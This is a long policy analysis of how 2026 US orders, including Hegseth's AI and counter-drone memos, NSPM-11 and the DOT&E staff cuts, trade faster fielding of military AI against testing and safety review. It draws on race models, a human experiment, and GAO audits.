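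The main model assumes that a disaster hurts both sides and is worse than losing. Neither assumption holds for a targeting tool that kills some of its own side's soldiers in a war for national survival. But the main results also hold in an extension where the harm falls mostly on the state that released the technology, as is more typical of ordinary weapons. Stafford and colleagues illustrate such harm with the more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil while the US military rushed to modernize its aircraft in the Second World War.

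Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models when two competing firms will stop advancing their technology. Each firm's profit grows with its own technology and shrinks with its rival's, but advancing the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where advancing would not be worthwhile even against a rival that had stopped. The firms can race until disaster is certain if they learn of a stop slowly enough, or if each doubts that the other is rational. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites related work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

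The slow-news case may not apply to munitions, even though armed forces hide what they field. In this model, the disaster comes from developing the technology, but a munition does most of its harm when it is used, and a commander can still refuse to fire it.

Models of the most extreme AI races differ on whether a larger disaster would slow anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race to artificial general intelligence however large the catastrophe is, because coming second is so bad for them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Small changes in assumptions produce opposite advice, so neither paper can settle what a procurement office should do about a drone with known safety problems.

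*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants played in pairs and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in each round. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

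The experiment's main predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often under the 90% ceiling as under the 60% one, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor was the rival's previous choice. In the fullest regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. Participants who fell behind also took more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions, so the title overstates the evidence. Players in this game bore the risks they took, so a programme manager whose mistakes harm other people has less reason to be cautious than they did.

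*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models on the same game and found that their policies were more extreme and less varied than people's. This is a reason not to use them to simulate rival officials in a war game.

### When speed is the safer choice

Supporters of speed can accept all of this and still argue that reviewers often underestimate the harm caused by delay. An interceptor that misses one drone in five is a poor product, but it may be a great improvement for a base that faces nightly drone attacks with no working defence. Fear of blame can also encourage delay, unlike in the shuttle case. There will be an inquiry if the interceptor hits a friendly aircraft, but if soldiers die because it was still in testing, the records will list them as killed by the enemy, and no one will ask the reviewers to explain. Reviewers who know this will be too slow. Early release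 can also reveal faults that no test range would have produced.

Formal models also support the argument about rivals. If a careless state is about to field a dangerous system, a careful state that slows down may only let the careless one go first. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a leader sometimes releases early partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In the version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues where everyone knows everything, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify, so the argument's premise is plausible. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the case for racing assumes that some other actor is racing or likely to. A lead also improves safety only if the leader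 uses it for testing.

Evidence could settle some of the arguments about releasing a system with a known fault. To justify release on the grounds of a present threat, a programme would need the current casualty rate and a trial comparing the faulty system with what troops have now. It would also need to show that a restricted release wouldn't provide most of the protection, and to say what reviewers would do with the extra days if release were delayed. If they would only be waiting for a signature, the case for releasing sooner is strong.

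A rival's lead is harder to establish. The useful evidence is what the rival has fielded rather than announced, whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and whether the rival would slow down if it saw the other side do so. Estimates of a rival's progress can be very wrong. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got, and Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. An office that wants to skip a test because of a rival should at least have to write down what it thinks the rival has, so that analysts outside the programme can check it.

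## What did the US orders of 2026 do to review times?

Three US orders in 2026 treated slow review as a danger in itself. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon a 30-day target for getting new commercial AI models to its staff. In June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which calls for faster adoption and rigorous testing. In September, Hegseth set time limits for reviews of counter-drone systems. It is hard to tell how much faster reviews have become, because the orders require reports to senior officials but no public figures on review times.

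### The January memo

In his AI strategy memo of January 9, Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He tells the department's chief digital and AI officer to agree with vendors on a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Meeting that schedule becomes "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

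On a strict reading, the 30-day rule requires only that the Pentagon be able to deploy a model within 30 days, and an official could still hold one back for longer. In practice, a vendor that wants the contract will promise 30 days, and an official who holds the model back will have to explain why. The same rule covers models that draft letters and models that rank targets. Hegseth does not make reliability a primary criterion. The only one he names besides 30-day deployment is "model objectivity", by which he means the absence of ideological tuning.

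The memo also changes what managers report. It creates seven "pace-setting projects", including an effort to develop drone-swarm tactics, a network of AI agents for battle management, and GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Each project's intended users had to first demonstrate it within six months, and its leaders report monthly on how fast they deploy. The chief digital and AI officer ranks a longer list of projects "by speed and impact". Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

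Hegseth did not order a matching count of errors, incidents or unresolved faults. "Mission impact" could capture some of them, since a model that mistakes buses for troop carriers does little to help a mission, but that depends on how the office defines the measure. In the previous section's inequality, the memo increases the manager's share of the loss from delay but does not change her share of the harm from failure. This makes early release more attractive to her even if the system is no safer.

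In the memo's most quoted sentence, Hegseth asks officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for the extent to which a model pursues the goals its developers or users intend. If he means that, he is telling officials to release models that may not behave as intended. But he also uses "align" in its ordinary sense, as when he wants policy guidance to align with the memo. "Imperfect alignment" could then mean that some offices have not yet agreed on a plan, which would make the sentence unremarkable management advice. The surrounding paragraph is about speed and cycle times, which fits either reading.

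If he meant the first, the sentence is too general to be right. Whether delay does more harm than failure depends on the system, as the examples of the analyst's tool and the armed drone showed. Safety reviewers are supposed to compare the two for each system, and a single ranking for every system removes that comparison.

### Testing as a "blocker"

Hegseth lists "blockers" that the department must eliminate, including obstacles to data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He doesn't distinguish the tests themselves from delays such as the queue for a test range or a second certification that repeats the first. A charitable reader would assume he means only the delays, which could be removed without losing evidence, but he also tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

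The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which may "waive non-statutory requirements" and escalate other obstacles. Much of the review sequence described earlier rests on Pentagon policy rather than statute, so the board could have the power to waive it. The memo does not list what the board may waive, so the right-hand column below is inferred from the wording.

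| Requirement | Basis | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing before a major programme leaves low-rate production | Statute | No |
| Realistic lethality testing for major munitions programmes | Statute | No |
| Operational testing of a middle-tier project | Pentagon policy | Apparently |
| Developmental testing under Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Apparently |
| Legal review of a new weapon | Pentagon policy | Apparently, although the law of war still applies to its use |
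| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Pentagon policy | Unclear, because the directive reserves this waiver for the Deputy Secretary |

The board could therefore have little effect on a large missile programme but a large one on the hypothetical Army project, particularly if the Army ran it as a middle-tier prototype. The Under Secretary is also in an awkward position, because the same official oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons, sits on the senior review before formal development, receives the new monthly speed reports and runs the board that removes barriers. Having all these duties could help one person see which tests are worth the time, but nobody on the testing side has a comparable power to slow a project down.

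The memo doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, give them an end date or tell DOT&E about them. Congress has asked for notice of each waiver under Directive 3000.09, but it is unclear whether the board's waivers would count.

Hegseth also told the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. That presumably includes the six "responsible AI" tenets of 2021, which already had limited force. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials in the GAO survey said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, although most had taken at least initial steps to follow them.

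### When models change faster than reviews

The best argument for the 30-day rule is that commercial models go out of date quickly. Hegseth writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The disadvantage of a slow review depends on how often a better model appears. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model takes the lead every seven weeks.

If a better model appears every seven weeks, a seven-week review that starts on the day of public release would end just as the next model came out. A 30-day review would leave troops 19 days with the best model available. A 90-day review would end 41 days after a better model had appeared, and about a week before the next one. Seven or eight new leading models would appear each year, and a team that reviewed one at a time for three months each would get through four.

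But a superseded model can still be useful. The new leader may be only slightly ahead on general tests of ability, and those tests are weak evidence of whether it can recognize a tank under a camouflage net. An office that always wants the leading model also has to change supplier, reconnect its software and retrain its staff each time the lead passes to another company.

Delaying an upgrade also does less harm than delaying a first release. An analyst waiting for a new model can still use the old one and loses only the improvement, while a base waiting for its first working defence against drones has no working defence in the meantime. Delaying an upgrade is harmful mainly when the new model fixes a serious fault in the old one, or when an opponent is already using the new model, for example to find weaknesses in American software.

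The Pentagon could meet the 30-day rule and still test for longer. The 30 days start at public release, so testers with earlier access would get extra weeks. They could keep a fixed set of trials and run each new model against the old one, which is much quicker than designing a new test. The Pentagon could also clear the model for office work on day 30 and withhold approval for targeting until field trials are complete. The memo neither forbids nor calls for this.

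### Speed and assurance in NSPM-11

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, the White House wants agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Its stated reasons are that earlier administrations imposed undue bureaucracy and that competitors are deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. Agencies had 120 days to change their procurement so that they could quickly adopt new models from several vendors.

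The assurance pillar, by contrast, requires agencies to ensure that AI technologies are "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The definitions are fairly demanding. For example, a robust system must maintain its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Under Directive 3000.09, engineers only have to show that the AI in a weapon is robust according to its design requirements, so a model trained for the desert might satisfy the directive but fail this definition in a wet forest.

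The assurance pillar doesn't require testing to be finished before release. The adoption pillar includes the words "without delay", but the assurance pillar has no comparable wording about timing, no pass mark and no official who can stop a deployment. An agency could release a model, begin testing it the next day and claim to have followed both pillars.

Another part of the assurance pillar could help reviewers by preventing vendors from silently replacing the model that testers approved. Agencies must make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so urgent repairs also need approval first. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by Fudan University, links this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The memorandum's rules on ending contracts with uncooperative vendors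 and the January memo's demand for "any lawful use" terms are part of the same dispute.

### The safeguards that NSPM-11 repealed

NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) "and associated guidance". President Biden signed NSM-25 in October 2024, and a framework on AI governance came with it. The framework prohibited some uses, including removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions, train its operators, and monitor it after release. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements in writing. NSM-25 also directed the government's AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models before public release.

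The White House said NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption". Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) quotes the phrase and calls its fairness debatable. The framework did require more paperwork for high-impact systems, but it also allowed a waiver when its practices would interfere with critical operations.

Much of what the repeal removed could return. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems and required the policy to be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies, "to the extent appropriate". Those civilian rules, set out in a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, require testing before deployment and an impact assessment for high-impact AI. The new policy would restore many of the old safeguards if it followed these rules closely, without broad exceptions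 for military use. NSPM-11 also has a classified annex, so outsiders may never see all of the rules.

### Favourable and critical readings

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption of AI by agencies to meet surging demand as compatible with fielding robust and controllable systems. Giovanni Rocco also welcomed the memorandum in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He highlights the updates to military AI policy and the plans to hire more technical staff. There is a good case for this view, since the annual review of Directive 3000.09 is new and probably needed for a policy whose last two versions came out in 2012 and 2023.

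*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which argues that the text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum's statement that it creates no right enforceable in court gives EPIC some support, but this wording is standard in presidential orders and would appear in a stricter memorandum too.

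These readers disagree mainly about documents that NSPM-11 calls for but does not include. The memorandum itself does not abolish any weapons test or shorten any review. Its effect on safety depends on what the Pentagon writes in the new version of Directive 3000.09 and in the standard test methods.

### Two overdue answers

The Pentagon had 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may be late, or it may have issued one without making it public. The defence committees of Congress should know which, since the Secretary must notify them of any change. Until a new version appears, the 2023 one is the best public guide, and a programme that starts now can't be sure which rules will apply when it reaches the review before fielding.

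The brief instructions for the rewrite require the new version to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to be consistent with all four pillars. The Pentagon could cite the adoption pillar to drop the senior review, or the assurance pillar to strengthen it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the rewrite could radically change the American approach to AI in war. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive was central to an argument in Washington over whether the safeguards on AI in military strikes are adequate. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules.

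A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, worried about the pace of the rewrite, asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the danger if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force. His office published some of his questions, with a deadline of June 26 for answers. In one, he asked whether the department had assessed the risk that an adversary could deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allies would withdraw permission for American bases or flights. Losing that permission could do more harm than the accident itself, but the loss would never appear in a programme manager's budget.

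The missing directive also leaves a gap in targeting policy. According to NDTV, the doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. The new version of Directive 3000.09 would be an obvious place for them.

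NSPM-11 also gave the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI to two White House officials. Those officials would review the methods before publication "where appropriate", and parts may be classified. There is no clear public sign of whether the deadline was met, and it could have been met without anything being published. The memorandum calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, but the range depends on money from Congress.

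Hegseth's 30-day target for new models took effect almost nine months before the common test methods were due. The faster procurement rules were due on the same day as the methods, so procurement offices could not have built the methods into the rules.

Plans for autonomous warfare have meanwhile moved ahead. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 19 letter from the two leaders of Project Agincourt, who promise that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that nobody will declare their systems ready "on paper". That principle is sound and more demanding than many test plans, but the letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the project's next milestones, which include nominating a commander by January 7, 2027,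 and reaching a first operating capability by October 1. None of the milestones she lists concerns testing or the directive.

### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth's memo of September 28 is much more specific. It applies to systems that detect or stop drones, and not to AI in general, so neither the analyst's tool nor the tank-hunting munition would benefit from it. Some of the systems it covers contain AI and others are simple jammers or sensors. The Pentagon's release, as The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted it, and the summary by ExecutiveGov give these main rules for reviewers:

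- The 10-day target for legal reviews applies to weapons. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, do not need an extensive review.
- A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- If another service or agency has already cleared a system, a test result or a safety measure, reviewers must use that work.
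- When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will give interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues.
- Anyone who refuses a request must sign a written explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the person who made the request must tell the Secretary's office.

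Most of these rules are meant to reduce waiting and duplication while leaving the tests in place. If the Army has checked whether a certain interceptor's battery catches fire, the Air Force gains little by checking again. The task force adopted standard testing guidelines in March, which makes it easier for one service to rely on another's results. It will also keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The drawback is that if the first safety board overlooks a fuze that arms early, every service that relies on its review also misses the fault, which a second board might have found.

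The Pentagon justifies the memo by arguing that officials should count delay as a risk to operations. Commanders who send out a patrol accept some danger to avoid a greater one, but an official who reviews a weapon usually sees only the hazards of using it. Kommersant's *Глава Пентагона поручил ускорить внедрение в армию систем борьбы с БПЛА*, a Russian newspaper report on the memo, relays Hegseth's complaint that approvals get stuck in slow, disconnected, sequential steps that put troops at risk. Drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers, some apparently in coordinated swarms, and a base whose commander waits four months for a jammer is exposed to them during that time.

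To correct this, officials must record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent reports from the corrected copy of the memo, dated November 5. This is a sensible way to address a real bias, since it puts the harm from waiting on paper next to the harm from an accident. But the published accounts mention no similar record of approvals that turned out badly. Only reviewers who refuse a system must sign an explanation, which goes to the task force responsible for getting such systems into use. A tired official with a doubtful case will therefore find it easier to approve. Recording both kinds of error would keep the benefit and remove most of the slant toward approval.

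The argument against delay is also stronger in some places than in others. The memo is mostly about bases, infrastructure and other sites inside the United States, where the main fear so far has been surveillance. Delay there may expose secrets, which is serious, but an interceptor that misses its target over a town can kill residents, and a jammer may interfere with aircraft. At a base under nightly attack abroad, delay leads to deaths, and there are probably fewer bystanders. As the Pentagon has described them, the rules on delay are the same in both places. The Pentagon adds that the memo does not authorize breaking the law or compromising public safety, and does not change the rules on when troops may use counter-drone weapons.

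The 10 days for legal review start only when reviewers have the "necessary information", and the release doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. The limit does little harm if a lawyer can insist on error rates near an airport before the 10 days start. But if the programme office can declare the file complete, the lawyer has 10 days to judge a weapon without the most important evidence. Under the corrected copy, services send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. Hegseth also removed a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy's help. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change to Vincent.

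For systems that use machine learning, the effect on review times depends mostly on how "material change" is interpreted, and the term is as open to interpretation as "substantially differ" in Directive 3000.09. If each retrained version of a model that recognizes drones counts as a new configuration, the safety board must review it again, which reduces the promised time savings. If it doesn't count, a system could go through a dozen versions after a single review, and the model used to fire at aircraft next year might have little in common with the one the board examined.

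## Do the US military's reviewers have the staff to keep up?

Time limits on reviews work only if reviewers are available to do them. On May 27, 2025, sixteen months before he signed the counter-drone memo, Hegseth ordered a deep cut to DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing. GAO has since published reports on DOT&E, the Pentagon's test policies, and the small team that supports the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. Both DOT&E and that team now have far fewer people than the Pentagon once thought they needed.

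### The order to cut DOT&E

Hegseth's main argument was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected to save $300 million a year. His memo cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, abolished all but one of its senior executive posts and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

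There is a reasonable case for a smaller office, because the armed services run the operational tests themselves and the Pentagon pays both the testers and the people who check their work. If other offices already did some of that checking, DOT&E could stop doing it without losing any evidence. But the Pentagon has not published an analysis showing which functions were redundant. In an August 12 letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the two armed services committees asked Hegseth for the studies behind the cut and the savings estimate. According to the letter, the Pentagon had acknowledged a year earlier that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review.

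The estimated saving of $300 million comes to about $3.1 million for each of the 96 abolished posts, so most of it must come from contracts and other spending rather than salaries. The main contractor was the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organization that manages the Pentagon's raw test data and helps DOT&E to analyse it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing test data for about two months when work on the contract stopped. They also lost some of their secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

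William LaPlante, a former head of acquisition at the Pentagon, said of such contractors that "you can't just grab [them] off the street". He also predicted, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, that the need for these experts would grow as weapons used more AI and complex software.

### How large was the cut?

Published figures for the cut range from about half to three-quarters of the office. The larger figure refers to authorized civilian posts, which fell by 76%, from 126 to 30. Twenty of the 126 were vacant, so the number of civilians at work fell by somewhat less. Other reports put the fall in total staff, including military officers, at 52%, from 94 to about 45. An office with 106 civilians cannot have a total staff of 94, so the two counts may come from different dates.

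GAO also broke down the civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 posts, 37 short of 126. The missing posts may have belonged to two directorates that Military Times reports DOT&E closed: one for net-centric, space and missile defence systems, and one for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Closing the emerging technologies directorate probably matters more for AI.

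DOT&E had recovered to 45 civilian posts by September 2025. The similar figure of about 45 for total staff is a separate count, which includes military officers and describes the office straight after the cut. The office sent six layoff notices between June and October, before a stopgap budget law paused layoffs across the government in November. By January 2026 the cyber programme had nine of its ten posts back, but the land warfare area had only five of its 19. The land warfare area would probably oversee tests of the vision model and armed drone in the invented Army project.

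The office's deputy directors also used to be senior executives, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals. Mid-level staff now do those jobs on top of their own, though the director told GAO he was working to turn the deputy jobs into senior supervisory posts. Rank helps when a tester has to persuade a general's programme office to add a trial that will make the programme miss a deadline.

Some of the changes helped. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some of DOT&E's processes, and the office gained a technical director.

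### Fewer programmes, more work per person

DOT&E had between 237 and 266 programmes on its oversight list in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024. In 2025 the list fell from 265 to 173. Some of the programmes had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. Those removals are harmless. DOT&E also removed programmes that it decided no longer needed its oversight. That could be a sound judgment or a way to cope with a lack of staff, and the lawmakers asked Hegseth how much the staff cuts had contributed.

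Other published counts of the list differ. Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before the removals, but in GAO's table it is the number after them. *Pentagon cuts to DOT&E could endanger troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a fall from 251 to 152, perhaps because POGO used lists from other dates. POGO names one of the dropped programmes, the Army's new XM7 rifle, which is meant to succeed a family of rifles whose malfunctions in Vietnam helped persuade Congress to create DOT&E.

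The shorter list of programmes did not make up for the lost posts. DOT&E had 2.1 programmes for each authorized civilian post before the cut, 5.8 at the lowest point and 3.8 after the partial recovery. If it started with 89 posts, the ratio before the cut was 3.0 and the increase was much smaller. Neither calculation includes the contractors, whose departure left the remaining staff with more to do.

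DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They mentioned a gap in electronic warfare expertise, which would be serious for the Army's armed drone. An officer who knows little about jamming could approve a test plan in which nobody jams the drone, and the test would then seem to show that the drone works.

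Oversight is most limited on the middle tier, the faster route for prototypes and mature technology. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of these projects, but by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its oversight list. Action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO reported this concern but did not claim that any service had done so. It suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these projects.

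### What the auditors could establish

GAO carried out its audit between January and June 2026. It compared staffing data from before and after the order, reviewed documents (including some from IDA), and interviewed officials at DOT&E, the Deputy Secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service. This is good evidence about capacity because posts, programmes and weeks without data can be counted.

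The evidence about the cuts' consequences is weaker. The most quoted finding is that they increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. The lawmakers and Military Times attribute this finding to GAO, but GAO's summary attributes it to the action officers. These officers know the work well, but they had just watched colleagues lose their jobs, which may have affected their judgment.

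No confirmed case has emerged of a weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts, but that is only slightly reassuring. A smaller test office will record fewer faults even if the weapons are no better, so a fall in reported faults would prove little. Researchers could compare field failures in the programmes DOT&E dropped with those in the programmes it kept, but some of the dropped programmes had already passed their tests and would probably look safer anyway. The clearest evidence would be an accident investigation that traced a fault to the lack of a test DOT&E used to insist on, but that would come only after the harm was done.

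The Pentagon has said little publicly. It gave GAO technical comments on the draft report and did not immediately answer questions from Breaking Defense. Congress had asked DOT&E to report on the reorganization's effect on testing within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. By May the office had not submitted that report, and in June it was still analysing its workforce and workload. The fiscal 2026 defence act also requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, which the lawmakers say the Pentagon is not doing.

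The lawmakers also complained that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website by July 31. The passage of law they quote requires an unclassified version for Congress but doesn't mention a website, so the removal may be lawful. Removing the reports could still weaken the testers. LaPlante argued in 2025 that the annual report made everyone more accountable because journalists and members of Congress read it, and that the Air Force's own testers might lack the clout to get a fault fixed.

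### Whether testing causes the delays

In a speech in November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In a memo that month, he told the department to reduce test oversight. His case is strongest if testing makes weapons late, and many programmes do attribute their delays to problems found in testing.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) instead attributes delays to unrealistic plans. The Pentagon expected its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for a similar group in 2019. GAO called testing the "canary in the coal mine". If a plan assumes that a sensor will work first time and it doesn't, people will blame the delay on the test that found the fault. Cancelling the test would protect the schedule, but troops would then discover the fault when they used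 the sensor.

GAO did agree with supporters of speed that the present kind of testing does little to help weapons arrive sooner, since it often comes too late to change the design cheaply. Its 13 recommendations would have the Pentagon and the services:

- involve testers when a programme writes its acquisition strategy
- test in repeated cycles as the design changes
- give testers access to digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a particular system
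- collect users' opinions throughout development

Pentagon policy already reflected some of these practices for software and urgent needs, but largely lacked them for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons. Repeated testing would suit the Army's vision model well, because testers could check each retrained version for new mistakes while the engineers still remembered what they had changed. But it would take more of the testers' time early in a project. The services' testers would do most of that work, and DOT&E would have fewer people to help them plan it.

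The Pentagon agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to the lawmakers' letter. GAO compared written policies and the documents of eight programmes with the practices of leading companies. This comparison is good evidence of what the rules leave out, but weaker evidence that new rules would speed up weapons delivery. GAO did not assess Hegseth's November memo, which came out months after it sent the Pentagon its draft.

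### The responsible AI tenets

DOT&E checks whether a particular system works, while the Pentagon's responsible AI programme was supposed to help every project build trustworthy AI from the start. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks followed them in May 2021 with a memo setting out six tenets, which cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, the validation of requirements, a responsible AI "ecosystem" and the AI workforce. In 2022 the Department of Defense turned the tenets into a plan of 64 actions and made its chief digital and AI officer responsible for tracking them.

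The programme was meant to speed up adoption. Its designers reasoned that commanders hesitate to use software they don't trust, so they would adopt it sooner if they had evidence that it was reliable. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". The January 2026 strategy memo changed the term's emphasis. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, responsible AI now means using models free from usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. A model could meet that condition and still be unreliable, for example by mistaking buses for troop carriers.

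The survey of ten AI projects described earlier comes from this October report. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components, such as military services and defence agencies. Six had identified operational risks, four had requirements not aligned with the tenets, and three were unsure about monitoring after deployment. A project can fall short of the tenets without being unsafe, but the respondents were describing their own projects and had some reason to describe them favourably.

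The whole department reported 378 AI uses in February 2026. Even if GAO had chosen its ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. The survey does show these problems in several parts of the Pentagon.

Records from the Responsible AI Division, the office behind the tenets, are firmer evidence. In February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts. By April, four years into the plan, 29 of the 64 actions were incomplete. The vacancies leave project teams with few people to ask about applying the tenets, but they don't mean that anyone skipped a review, because the division does not approve or block individual systems. Officials in the survey said better access to such expertise would help them.

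The division also runs the Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to solve shared problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that the division had been too busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, to organize meetings. Four components said they had difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased, ExecutiveGov reports. The council still had no charter specifying its members' duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

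The same month that the council resumed, the Pentagon changed who the chief digital and AI officer reports to, from the Deputy Secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. The change could bring AI policy closer to the engineers who test weapons, but concerns about a rushed system now have to pass through one more level to reach the Deputy Secretary.

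GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon had done neither by October 22, though only eight days had passed since publication. The staffing promise is more doubtful, because officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured.

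## What happens when an AI company and the military disagree on whether a model is ready?

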